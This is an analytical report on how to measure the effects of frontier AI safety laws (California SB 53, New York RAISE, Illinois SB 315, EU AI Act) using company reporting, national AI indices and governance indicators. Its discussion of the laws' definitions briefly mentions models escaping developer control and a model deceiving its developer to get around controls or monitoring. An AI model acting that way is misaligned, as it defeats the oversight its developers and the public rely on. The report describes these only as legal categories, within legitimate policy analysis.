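# Measuring the effects of specific AI regulations with national indicators and company reporting

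## What would count as an effect of an AI safety rule?

Since 2025, a few governments have placed legal duties on the companies that train the most capable AI systems. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require these companies, or soon will require them, to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. Legislators want these rules to make disasters less likely and to let officials and the public see what the companies are doing. It is harder to establish whether such a rule works than whether companies obey it. Compliance leaves documents that can be checked, but measuring an effect requires estimating what would have happened without the rule and comparing that with what did happen.

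The three state laws share most of their wording. AGORA's archive copy of the Californian statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. The EU AI Act sets a lower computing threshold for its strictest duties. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act.

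| Law | Whom it binds | From when | Main duties | Maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | 1 January 2026 | Large developers: publish and follow a frontier AI framework. All: transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
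| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | All: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

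The size and scope of the penalties affect what changes to expect. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that California's penalty clause covers, so the fine alone gives a weak reason to change expensive practices, though bad publicity may give a stronger one. In all three states, the main penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they do not face these fines if they fail to.

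### From the legal text to harm

A safety rule works through several steps, and it can fail at any of them. Legislators write the rule, and companies may or may not comply. Compliance may change how a company builds and releases models, and that change may lower the chance that a model contributes to a disaster, which would mean fewer disasters in the long run. The duty to publish a frontier AI framework, which all three state laws contain, is a useful example because outsiders can see a lot of the early steps and very little of the later ones.

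SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risks of the company's internal use of its models. Under the statute, the company decides where the thresholds lie and how strong the mitigations must be. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks, which the RAISE Act itself does not do.

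Anyone can check whether a large developer has posted its framework online, whether the framework covers all ten topics, and whether a justification appears within 30 days of a material change. It is harder to check whether the developer implements and complies with the framework, because the evidence is inside the company, which may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. California can fine a large developer for breaking a framework it wrote itself, so a cautious legal department may well prefer vague promises to firm ones. A company that weakened its framework and then followed it would have a perfect compliance record, and I know of no way to rule this out from compliance data alone.

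Company behaviour means what staff do, such as running a dangerous-capability test they would otherwise have skipped, or holding back a release because of the result. Some of this becomes public because a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers also send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the state's public records law exempts these from disclosure. Outside researchers therefore learn about behaviour mostly from the company's own published summaries.

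Risk is a probability, so people can't observe it directly. They estimate it from proxies, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards or how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task. A framework lowers the risk only if it changes something the risk depends on. Even a real improvement at one company may barely change the total risk if people who would have misused its model can use a comparable one from a developer the law doesn't cover.

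Harm leaves records: deaths, injuries, damaged property. It is also the step furthest from the framework, with the most other causes in between.

A rule may have aims other than reducing risk. In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature declares its intent to create more transparency and adds that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. If published frameworks helped officials understand the industry better but left the risk unchanged, the law would still have achieved one of its stated aims. An evaluator has to decide which aim to test before choosing a measure.

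### Activity, behaviour and outcomes

Scholars of regulation faced these problems long before AI. In 2012, the law professor Cary Coglianese wrote an expert paper, *Measuring Regulatory Performance*, for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It distinguishes measures of regulatory activity (what the authorities do), behaviour (what the regulated companies do) and outcomes (the conditions in the world that the rule exists to improve).

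For SB 53, activity would include whether the Office of Emergency Services has set up its channel for incident reports, how many reports it has reviewed and how many cases the Attorney General has brought. These measures are easy to collect, and some will be available every year, because from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. They are also easy to misread, since a year without a lawsuit could mean either that companies obeyed the law or that the Attorney General was not looking for violations. Published frameworks and pre-release tests count as behaviour, while the level of risk and the harm count as outcomes.

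The measures people care about most are the hardest to connect to a rule. *Two papers on regulatory performance* (2012), a blog notice from when the OECD paper was published, described that paper as discussing the complexity of attributing changes in economic or welfare outcomes to changes in regulation. Activity is easier to connect to a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule improved anything. For example, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports because SB 53 requires it to, but the reviews make nobody safer unless they lead to some change.

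Governments have not solved this problem for older kinds of regulation either. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) summarised an OECD report on the procedures member countries use to make and review their rules, such as impact assessments and public consultations. Countries had many of these procedures, but the OECD said governments needed to do more to evaluate which of them advanced policy goals, for example by cutting compliance costs or increasing the benefits of regulations. The effects of an AI rule also include unintended costs, such as staff hours that a company moves from safety research to paperwork.

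*Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese, 2015) puts articulating the attributes of an excellent regulator before assessing a particular regulator against them. Following the same order when evaluating an AI rule guards against the common temptation to start from whatever data the rule generates and declare that to be the goal.

### Full compliance, no effect

The effect of a requirement is the difference between an outcome with the requirement in place and what that outcome would have been without it, for the same companies in the same period. Researchers can measure the first outcome but cannot measure the second, called the counterfactual, because those companies went through that period only once, with the requirement in place. Researchers must therefore estimate the counterfactual from earlier years, from companies outside the rule or from some other similar case. Attribution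 means showing that a change came from this particular requirement and not from another law, a competitor's example or customer demand.

Measuring compliance doesn't require knowing what companies would have done without the rule, so compliance can be complete even when the rule has no effect. According to the findings in California's SB 53, the major developers had already voluntarily made publishing frontier AI frameworks an industry best practice, and the New York statute repeats this almost word for word. Suppose a rule requires five companies to publish frameworks. Four had done so before the rule, and the fifth was planning to publish in the spring regardless. A year later, all five have published one. Compliance is 100% and a before-and-after comparison shows a rise from four to five, but the rule had no effect on the number of frameworks.

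A before-and-after comparison can also understate a law's effect, or miss a large one entirely, when the law keeps companies from dropping a voluntary practice. Suppose two of the four early publishers would have withdrawn their frameworks under competitive pressure, but the law stopped them. There are five frameworks with the law and there would have been three without it, so the law's effect is two, but the before-and-after comparison shows a gain of only one.

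Both legislatures also found that some developers were not providing information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. Any effect of the framework duty would therefore probably appear in the content of the frameworks, especially at the companies that used to disclose least, and counting the frameworks would miss it.

Overlapping laws also make a rule's effect harder to define. The Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, two years after California's and one year after New York's, and lists the same ten topics. It should therefore add almost nothing for a company already subject to the other two. The Illinois audit requirement does not overlap in this way, because neither California nor New York requires an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Removing any one state's framework duty may change little while the others remain,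 even though removing all of them might change a lot. An estimate of what would have happened without a rule therefore has to specify which other rules remain.

### Effects before the start date and outside the law's reach

Companies can read a bill long before it binds them. California's law was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect three months later, on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The gap is much longer in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December and signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026, almost eighteen months before its first framework and audit duties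 begin.

A company that expects an auditor in 2028 has good reason to start keeping better records in 2026 or 2027. If it does, a researcher who uses 2027 as the baseline will underestimate the rule's effect, because the baseline will already include the improvement. Anticipation can also work against a rule's purpose. The transparency report is due when a company deploys a new model, so a company could rush a release before the start date to avoid it. Companies may also prepare early for a text that is later replaced. New York's amendment, for example, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

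A spillover is an effect on companies or places that a rule does not legally bind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since developers will run their most advanced systems both in those states and across the country. Levi and colleagues, writing about the same act, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. The statutes give some support to both descriptions. Their framework requirements are nearly the same, so one published document could probably satisfy all three, but their incident deadlines and audit requirements differ. Both descriptions are lawyers' readings of the texts, and neither measures what companies do in the other 47 states.

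A California safety rule could plausibly affect users in other states and companies it doesn't cover. Anyone can read a framework on a public website, and a company that adds a safeguard to a model for Californian users has little reason to remove it for everyone else. A developer below the $500 million threshold may also copy the larger companies' frameworks because its customers have come to expect one. These spillovers spread whatever benefit the rule has, but they make its effect harder to measure by comparing companies inside and outside the law. If both groups improve equally, the difference between them is zero even if the rule had a large effect.

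### Why a year without a catastrophe says so little

Counting disasters instead of measuring the intermediate steps would probably reveal little about a rule's effect, because the disasters in question should be very rare with or without the rule. The state laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

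A year without such an event is only weak evidence that a rule works. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an event is 2% a year without a rule and that a good rule halves it to 1%. The probability of a year with no event is then 99% if the rule works and 98% if it has no effect. Someone who starts the year thinking the rule has a 50% chance of working should end it at 50.3%, and should be at about 52.5% after ten quiet years in a row. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the rule's favour from quiet years alone would take nearly three centuries, and that assumes the underlying risk stays constant, which is unlikely for a technology that changes this quickly.

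A catastrophe would be more informative, though probably less than people would assume. In the same example, it is twice as likely under the useless rule as under the good one, so a 50% chance that the rule works would fall to about one in three. A disaster could still happen in the first year of a rule that had halved the risk, and people would no doubt blame the rule.

The incident reports that the laws require only partly avoid this problem, because the laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Only one category requires no injury or damage. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour,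 and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights would not by itself trigger a report if it had hurt nobody so far. Near misses like this are more frequent than catastrophes, and an evaluator could learn more from them about whether safeguards hold, but these definitions do not require companies to report them.

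## What do national AI indices measure, and could one rule move them?

Most of the evidence on whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act changes anything will stay inside a few companies, so people may turn to published national AI rankings instead. Universities, consultancies and research institutes produce these rankings, often every year. Most use a composite index, which scales, weights and combines many indicators into a single score per country. A reporting law might well raise a country's score, but mostly because some producers count the law itself rather than because it made AI safer.

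### Six indices and what goes into them

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes both the AI Index and the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which are easy to mix up. The AI Index is a yearly report that gives no country an overall score. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together legislative records, national strategies, congressional hearings and public spending. The chapter warns that its data on national strategies show only what governments have published and should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

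*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a composite index of AI vibrancy, defined as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The index scores 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight pillars. Most of the indicators count things like journal articles, patents, private investment and supercomputers. Three concern policy: whether the country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed, and how often AI comes up in legislative proceedings. All six indicators in the Responsible AI pillar, whose name sounds closer to safety, count submissions to academic conferences. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer release that extends the data to 2024 and uses fewer indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that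 there are now 23, in seven pillars.

The Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, covers far more countries. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 of them on 69 indicators in six pillars. It is meant to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Safety rules fit best under the Governance pillar, which covers principles that protect people's rights, the government's own conduct when it uses AI, and regulatory compliance. The Resilience pillar also touches on safety because it covers whether the government monitors new risks to national security.

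The six Oxford pillars do not seem to count equally. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th in AI Readiness Index, lagging behind neighbors* gives total scores for the five Central Asian countries. Four of these totals match a weighted average of the published pillar scores to two decimal places if the weights are 15% each for Governance and for Public Sector Adoption, 25% each for AI Infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion, and 10% each for the remaining two. Turkmenistan's total doesn't fit these weights, but it is probably a mistake, because it doesn't fit the country's rank of 159th either.

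Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* compares nine AI indices. One is the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose 2024 edition covers 138 countries with 19 indicators on human rights, governance and national capacity. According to Puerta Pereira, this index is limited because it measures stated commitments and policies instead of actual deployment, and because countries' scores depend on self-reported data.

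The remaining two indices share a framework. The AGILE Index (AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation) grew from 14 countries in its first edition, in February 2024, to 40 countries and 43 indicators in 2025. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduces the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which applies the AGILE framework to safety alone. It scores 40 countries on their safety laws, safety institutes, safety research, recorded incidents, participation in international meetings and planning against existential risk. This makes it the obvious index to check for a safety rule's effect on a country's score.

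| Index | Edition and coverage | Indicators and weights | Closest match to a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | 2026, data mostly to 2024 or 2025; 127 countries in the 2025 edition | No overall score; 63 indicators in the 2025 edition | Legislative records |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | 2025, data to 2024; 36 countries in the 2024 edition | Reportedly 23, down from 42; Stanford staff set default weights | Number of AI laws passed |
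| Government AI Readiness Index | 2025, corrected in January 2026; 195 countries | 69; Governance apparently 15% of the total | Governance pillar |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 2024; 138 countries | 19; a specific weight for each pillar | Stated policies and commitments |
| AGILE Index | 2025; 40 countries | 43 in 17 dimensions and four pillars | Policy documents on AI governance |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | February 2025; 40 countries | 12 dimensions in six pillars | National AI safety laws |

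### Mostly rules, very few outcomes

A rules-based indicator measures what the law says or which bodies exist, while an outcome-based indicator measures what happens in practice. Many indicators in these indices instead count resources or activity. The number of patents, for example, measures neither a country's rules nor whether anyone is safer. In the 2024 edition of the Vibrancy Tool, two of the 42 indicators are clearly rules-based (the national strategy and the number of laws passed), and none measures a safety outcome. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators do not capture how far businesses put responsible AI into practice, which a country's vibrancy in responsible AI also depends on.

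The *Global Index for AI Safety* has more indicators of both kinds. Its rules-based indicators cover laws, technical frameworks, safety institutes and signatures on international declarations, while its indicator for recorded incidents is intended to be outcome-based. The pillar on laws and frameworks is supposed to evaluate the "completeness and effectiveness" of a country's instruments, but its method is a survey of public information about which instruments exist. The researchers found at least one instrument in 17 of the 40 countries, and both a law and a technical or policy framework in nine. They noted that most of the laws deal with cybersecurity and information security, and that few target AI safety specifically. A survey like this can establish that a law exists and perhaps how much it covers, but measuring effectiveness would require evidence about what companies did.

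Judging by a rough test, the Governance pillar of the Oxford index measures much besides the legal duties on AI developers. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 European Union countries, so their scores should be close together if the pillar mainly measured those duties. In the table that Iida and colleagues published, the scores range from 70.64 for Croatia to 94.57 for Ireland. The United States, which has no federal law of this kind, scores 82.50, in the middle of the European range. The pillar's breadth is reasonable for an index of government readiness, but it makes the pillar a poor tool for evaluating a single duty in the AI Act.

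### How a law turns into points

Fattorini and colleagues set out their arithmetic in full, and it is typical of composite indices. First they put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the lowest value among the countries and 100 the highest:

scaled indicator = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Then they take a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars. Leaving the pillars aside, and using weights that add up to 1, the calculation is:

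score = (weight 1 × indicator 1) + (weight 2 × indicator 2) + … + (last weight × last indicator)

Suppose an index has 40 equally weighted indicators, and one records whether a country requires AI developers to report serious incidents. That indicator is 0 without such a law and 100 with one. Passing the law therefore raises the country's score by 100/40 = 2.5 points, before any company has filed a report, hired anyone or changed a model.

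Another of the 40 indicators might measure an outcome, such as how often independent testers fail to break the safeguards of the most widely used models. If it improves by 10 points over the next two years, which would probably take a good deal of engineering, the country's score rises by 0.025 × 10 = 0.25 points. The law therefore raises the score by 2.5 points if it achieves nothing and by 2.75 points if it causes the whole improvement. Someone who sees only the total would have trouble telling these cases apart, especially with 38 other indicators changing at the same time.

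Ranks make small differences look larger. According to 24.kg, Kazakhstan ranked 58th on the Oxford index with 56.70 points and Uzbekistan ranked 62nd with 56.11, a gap of four places but only 0.59 points. When scores are this close, 2.5 points for passing a law could move a country up several places and attract news coverage.

How much one law can move an index depends largely on how the index is built. The Oxford index has 69 indicators, so each carries about 1.4% of the total on average. The AI and Democratic Values Index, which Puerta Pereira also describes, has only 12 questions, and its producers give one point for a yes, half a point for a partial yes and nothing for a no. A law that changed one answer from no to yes would add about 8% of the maximum score.

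An indicator also counts for more when its pillar contains few others. In the 2024 Vibrancy Tool, the policy pillar has three indicators and the research pillar has 13. If pillars were weighted equally, and indicators equally within each pillar, the number of laws passed (policy) would count for about 4.2% of the total and the number of notable machine-learning models (research) for under 1%. The actual default weights are different, because the tool uses the median of weights that four senior members of the AI Index team each assigned by judgement. They thought education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave both pillars lower weights because the data covered too few countries.

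A simple count of AI laws gives the same weight to a ban on deepfakes and a duty to report incidents. It may also leave out laws from earlier years that are still in force. Fattorini and colleagues calculate the index from data for each calendar year, so if the indicator counts only laws passed that year, a country would gain points in the year it enacts a law and lose them the next.

In all these cases, the producers have decided in advance that having a law, or having more laws, is good. That may be sensible in an index of government activity, but using the score as evidence that laws work is circular. A researcher who used the 40-indicator index above to compare countries with and without an incident-reporting law would find a 2.5-point advantage for countries with the law, even if every company had ignored it.

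### Moving without changing, and changing without moving

The scale runs from the lowest country to the highest, so each country's score depends on what other countries do. Suppose a country passes five AI laws in a year, while the most active country passes 20 and the least active passes none. The first country scores 25 on this indicator. If it passes five again the next year but the most active country passes 40, its score falls to 12.5. The indicator has a weight of 0.025, so this drop takes about 0.3 points off the country's total, more than the hypothetical improvement in safeguards added.

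The opposite case matters more for AI safety, because a rule's benefits can spill over into other countries. Suppose three countries have 100, 60 and 20 incidents a year, and an index scores them from 0 for the most incidents to 100 for the fewest. They score 0, 50 and 100. If a rule in one country leads to a safer model that halves incidents everywhere, the counts fall to 50, 30 and 10, but the scores stay the same. This kind of scaling removes any change that affects all countries in the same proportion or by the same amount.

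Missing data can also move a score. When a country has no figure for an indicator, Fattorini and colleagues use that year's median across all countries. Suppose the median is 40 on the scaled indicator, and a new reporting duty then produces the country's first real figure, 30. In the 40-indicator example, the country's total would fall by 0.25 points, even though conditions there may not have changed. Officials would now know more about those conditions, which is one purpose of a reporting duty.

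### Country scores and company duties

California's penalties can apply to only a handful of companies, whereas a national index covers a population, an economy and a government. Even a large change in how those companies test their models could affect the index only through indicators that nobody designed to detect it.

Some indicators could move in the wrong direction. The 2024 edition of the Vibrancy Tool gives countries credit for the number of notable machine-learning models and foundation models they produce. If a company canceled a dangerous release because of a risk assessment under SB 53, the United States would have one model fewer and a slightly lower research score, even though legislators would presumably consider the cancellation a success.

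The *Global Index for AI Safety* comes closest to measuring company behaviour. Industry accounts for 40% of its pillar on existential risk, and the researchers based the industry scores on the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave individual companies in 2024 for their existential safety strategies. The other 60% is for government strategy, where the researchers found nothing to score in any of the 40 countries. Four American companies had grades: D+ for Anthropic, D− for OpenAI, and F for both xAI and Meta. If the six pillars counted equally and the researchers averaged the four companies' grades, raising one company from the lowest grade to the highest would add about 1.7 points to the American total.

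The same pillar shows how awkward it is to assign companies to countries. The researchers gave Google DeepMind's grade to the United Kingdom. DeepMind is based in London, but its owner, Google, is Californian. If Google improved its safety strategy because of SB 53, a Californian law, the improvement would appear in the British score.

National indices are also a poor match for American AI law, because the frontier laws in the United States are state laws. Stanford HAI reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills in 2025 while federal policy moved towards deregulation. An index that codes only national legislation would miss SB 53. If it included state laws, a single American score would combine both trends and treat three states' rules as the rules of all 50. The *Global Index for AI Safety* seems to have a related problem in Europe. Germany is the only EU member among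 its nine countries with both a law and a technical or policy framework, although the AI Act had entered into force across the whole EU six months before the index was published.

### Late data and moving methods

The data also arrive late. The latest release of the Vibrancy Tool came out in November 2025 with figures up to 2024. At that pace, data for 2026, the first year SB 53 applied, will appear in late 2027. New York's law will by then have been in force for most of a year, and readers may easily attribute the 2026 figures to it. Data for the first year of Illinois audits would appear in late 2029. A government deciding within a year or two whether to keep, amend or repeal a requirement would have to do so without these figures.

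By then the index may also have changed. Until 2024 the Oxford index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, with about 40 indicators in three pillars. For 2025 its producers changed what it measures, along with the indicators and pillars. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the same edition. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to a growing body of evidence about Chinese AI, and think China's true position is higher still. They may be right, but because the two editions measure different things, comparing their ranks cannot show how much China changed.

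The first version of the 2025 edition, published in December, also contained incorrect scores and ranks, and Oxford Insights replaced it in January 2026. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) had reported the country at 49th, but the corrected table has it at 43rd. The correction moved the Philippines six places, almost as many as the seven it had reportedly gained over the year. It also moved South Korea from 8th to 5th and Taiwan from 26th to 31st.

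The Vibrancy Tool has the same problem. AI Spectrum India celebrated India's climb from seventh to third and credited it partly to the government's renewed focus on AI. In the same article, it reported that Stanford had cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23. Unless Stanford recalculated the older ranking with the new list, the cut could explain part of the climb. The outlet also dates the new figures to 2025, but HAI says the data end in 2024.

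Coverage of Kazakhstan shows how people use an index to judge a law. The country enacted its first comprehensive AI law in 2025. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* reported that the country had climbed from 76th to 60th on the Oxford index, though the corrected table puts it at 58th. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* said that political and governance initiatives had strengthened the country's position, and cited the new law as its example.

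The law could account for some of Kazakhstan's climb. The country scored 64.63 on Governance, which has a weight of 15% in the total score. If 20 of those points came from the law, Kazakhstan would have scored 3 points less in total without them and ranked about 65th instead of 58th. But the change of method could account for the whole climb, and the effects of the two can't be separated using the published ranks. Even if they could, the result would only show how the index's producers scored the law, because the Governance score doesn't measure whether any developer in Kazakhstan did something differently. The Governance score also doesn't explain the country's strong result in Public Sector Adoption, which Digital Watch attributes to digital government services.

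### Why 362 incidents say nothing about a law

The AI Index also includes a yearly count of documented AI incidents, which looks much more like an outcome. The reported count rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. This increase doesn't support either an opponent's argument that AI rules have failed or a supporter's argument for more of them.

None of the American state laws was in force in either year, so the two counts could at most serve as a baseline for them. It would not be a very good one, because companies may have started preparing for SB 53 before it took effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last five months of 2025, and without fines.

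The events counted are also mostly not the kind that the state laws address. The AI Index has drawn its count from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. The database includes scams with cloned voices, faked intimate images, accidents with self-driving cars and chatbots that gave harmful advice. Many of these involve systems far below the computing threshold in the state laws, and very few would meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Conversely, an incident that a company reported under SB 53 may never enter the public database, because California will publish only anonymised totals.

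Interpreting a count also requires a denominator, meaning the amount of activity that produced it. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, 362 incidents would mean a 22% fall in incidents per use. If use grew by a quarter, incidents per use would have risen by about 24%.

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who is counting. The *Global Index for AI Safety* takes its incidents from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which searches news coverage. The monitor recorded 366 incidents in 2022 and 7,979 in 2024. The 2024 figure, which runs only to October, is about 34 times the AI Index's count for that year and nearly 22 times the monitor's own count for 2022. Over those two years, generative AI went from a specialist subject to daily news. Some of the growth was surely real harm, but press attention must account for a lot of it. Reporting habits can distort counts even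 when companies do the reporting.

Even if some rule did prevent 20 incidents in 2025, the series would show a steep rise either way, to 362 with the rule or 382 without it.

A rule could also move a country's score in either direction. The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives countries with more recorded incidents a lower score in its safety environment pillar. A country that passed a reporting law could therefore gain points in one pillar for having the law and lose points in another because more incidents became public. Its total score could rise, fall or stay the same, and none of these results would show whether the law had made anyone safer.

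### Where the indices do help

The individual entries in these indices are still useful for evaluating AI rules. Most simply, they help an evaluator find out which places have a rule and since when, which is necessary for comparing places with and without it. The research teams behind the indices have already done much of this search. The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists national safety institutes with the month each one began. Stanford HAI's chapter dates the main policy events of 2025, including the signing of SB 53 and the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models. An evaluator would still have to read the laws, since a database entry seldom shows whom a duty binds or what the penalty is.

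Indices are also a reasonable first guide to state capacity. An incident-reporting law needs an office with people who can read the reports and act on them, and the same law may work in one country and fail in another for that reason alone. Some of the most useful findings by Iida and colleagues are counts that don't appear in any ranking. In sub-Saharan Africa, they found 13 countries whose AI strategies commit to monitoring risks, but only four that set out a detailed method for assessing them. That gap is a better guide to readiness to enforce a safety rule than a regional average would be.

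The same data can help an evaluator choose comparison countries, if they look at the component scores as well as the total. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan have almost the same overall score on the Oxford index, but Kazakhstan scores 64.63 on Governance and 73.59 on Public Sector Adoption, while Uzbekistan scores 79.13 and 64.42. Neither may be a good match for a study of a rule on AI developers, since the comparison country most needs to have companies that the rule would cover. Matching on the few indicators that plausibly affect the outcome is safer than matching on a score that mixes in internet speed or the number of patents.

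Some producers make this kind of unbundling easy. Oxford Insights offers its full dataset for download. The Vibrancy Tool shows each indicator's raw value next to the scaled one and lets users set any weight between 0 and 10. Users who set all but one weight to zero get a single indicator over several years, which they can check against its source and compare with the date of a law. None of the indicators in the 2024 edition measures what frontier developers do about catastrophic risk, so someone studying SB 53 would be left with a series on legislation or conference papers. They would at least know what the series measured, which readers quickly lose sight of when indicators are combined into one number, as happened with the World Bank's much older governance indicators.

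## What did earlier work on governance indicators find?

The World Bank has published the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) since 1999. Governance here means how authority in a country is exercised, including how citizens choose and monitor a government and how well its police and courts work. Nobody can observe governance directly, and the same problem faces anyone trying to score a country's AI safety. The WGI's producers can now estimate how uncertain each score is. Connecting a change in a score to a particular law has proved much harder, and they advise users not to try it with these indicators alone.

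### How the indicators combine 35 sources

The economists Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay created the Worldwide Governance Indicators with Pablo Zoido-Lobatón. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) describe the original method in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, and Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, describe the revised version that a new World Bank team introduced in 2025. Over 200 economies receive six scores, which cover how much say citizens have over their government, how likely it is to be overthrown by force, public services ("government effectiveness"), the rules for business ("regulatory quality"), respect for the law, and the control of corruption. Unlike the producers of most AI indices, the World Bank does not combine these scores into one, because the result would be too broad to interpret.

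The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are based on 35 existing sources: 14 surveys of households or firms and 21 expert assessments. All of these sources record perceptions. Bribes rarely leave a written record, so there may be few other ways to measure corruption. Perceptions can also reveal a gap between a law and its application, and a government can't improve them just by passing a law that an index counts.

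The method for combining the sources is called an unobserved-components model. It treats each source as a noisy reading of something nobody can see, a bit like several cheap thermometers in one room, some in Celsius and some in Fahrenheit, some steadier than others. In simplified form:

source's score = a + b × (true governance + error)

The numbers a and b convert each source to common units. The model then takes a weighted average, in which a source's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its error (how widely the errors spread). Since there is no perfect measure of governance to check against, the model estimates a source's accuracy largely from how well it agrees with the others.

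The same calculation gives each country a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of its score:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(1 + the sum of 1 ÷ error variance over the country's sources)

With four sources whose errors each have a variance of 1, the standard error is 1/√5, or about 0.45. With 16 such sources, it falls to 0.24. Most scores lie between −2.5 and 2.5. The published margin of error extends 1.64 standard errors on either side of the score, and if the model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 90% chance of lying within that range.

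Kaufmann and Kraay's earlier article, *Governance Indicators* (2008), shows how much pooling sources reduces error. It compared ratings of the same countries by economists at the World Bank and the African Development Bank, who had filled in an identical questionnaire. Their ratings for transparency, accountability and corruption had a correlation of only 0.67. If both banks were measuring the same thing with equally large errors, those errors had a standard deviation of 0.70. By comparison, the pooled corruption score for a typical country in 2006 had a standard error of 0.17.

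Pooling works this well only if the sources' errors are independent. The staff of a single organisation often score every component of an index, so any bias they have can affect all the components, and averaging won't remove it.

### When a difference means nothing

Take three hypothetical countries, each with a standard error of 0.17. The first scores 0.10, the second 0.40 and the third 1.20. Their 90% ranges are:

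| Country | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| Third | 1.20 | 0.92 to 1.48 |

The first two ranges overlap, so by the producers' rule of thumb those countries' scores do not differ by a statistically significant amount, although a ranking could place them many positions apart. The third country differs significantly from both. Kaufmann and Kraay give a real example of this pattern for government effectiveness. Zambia scores higher than Guatemala, but their ranges overlap, while Mauritius scores well above both and its range overlaps with neither.

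With these standard errors, this rule requires two scores to be at least 0.56 apart so that their ranges don't overlap, whereas a standard test at the 90% level would require a gap of about 0.39 if the errors were independent. Even so, Jiang and colleagues found that over 60% of country pairs differed significantly in 2024. The indicators can therefore identify large differences between countries.

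They are much less informative about change within a country, which is what an evaluator of a new law would want to see. Kaufmann and Kraay calculated how often a country's ranges in two different years failed to overlap:

| Time between the two scores | Share of changes that were significant |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 3% |
| 10 years | 7% |
| 27 years (1996 to 2023) | 13% |

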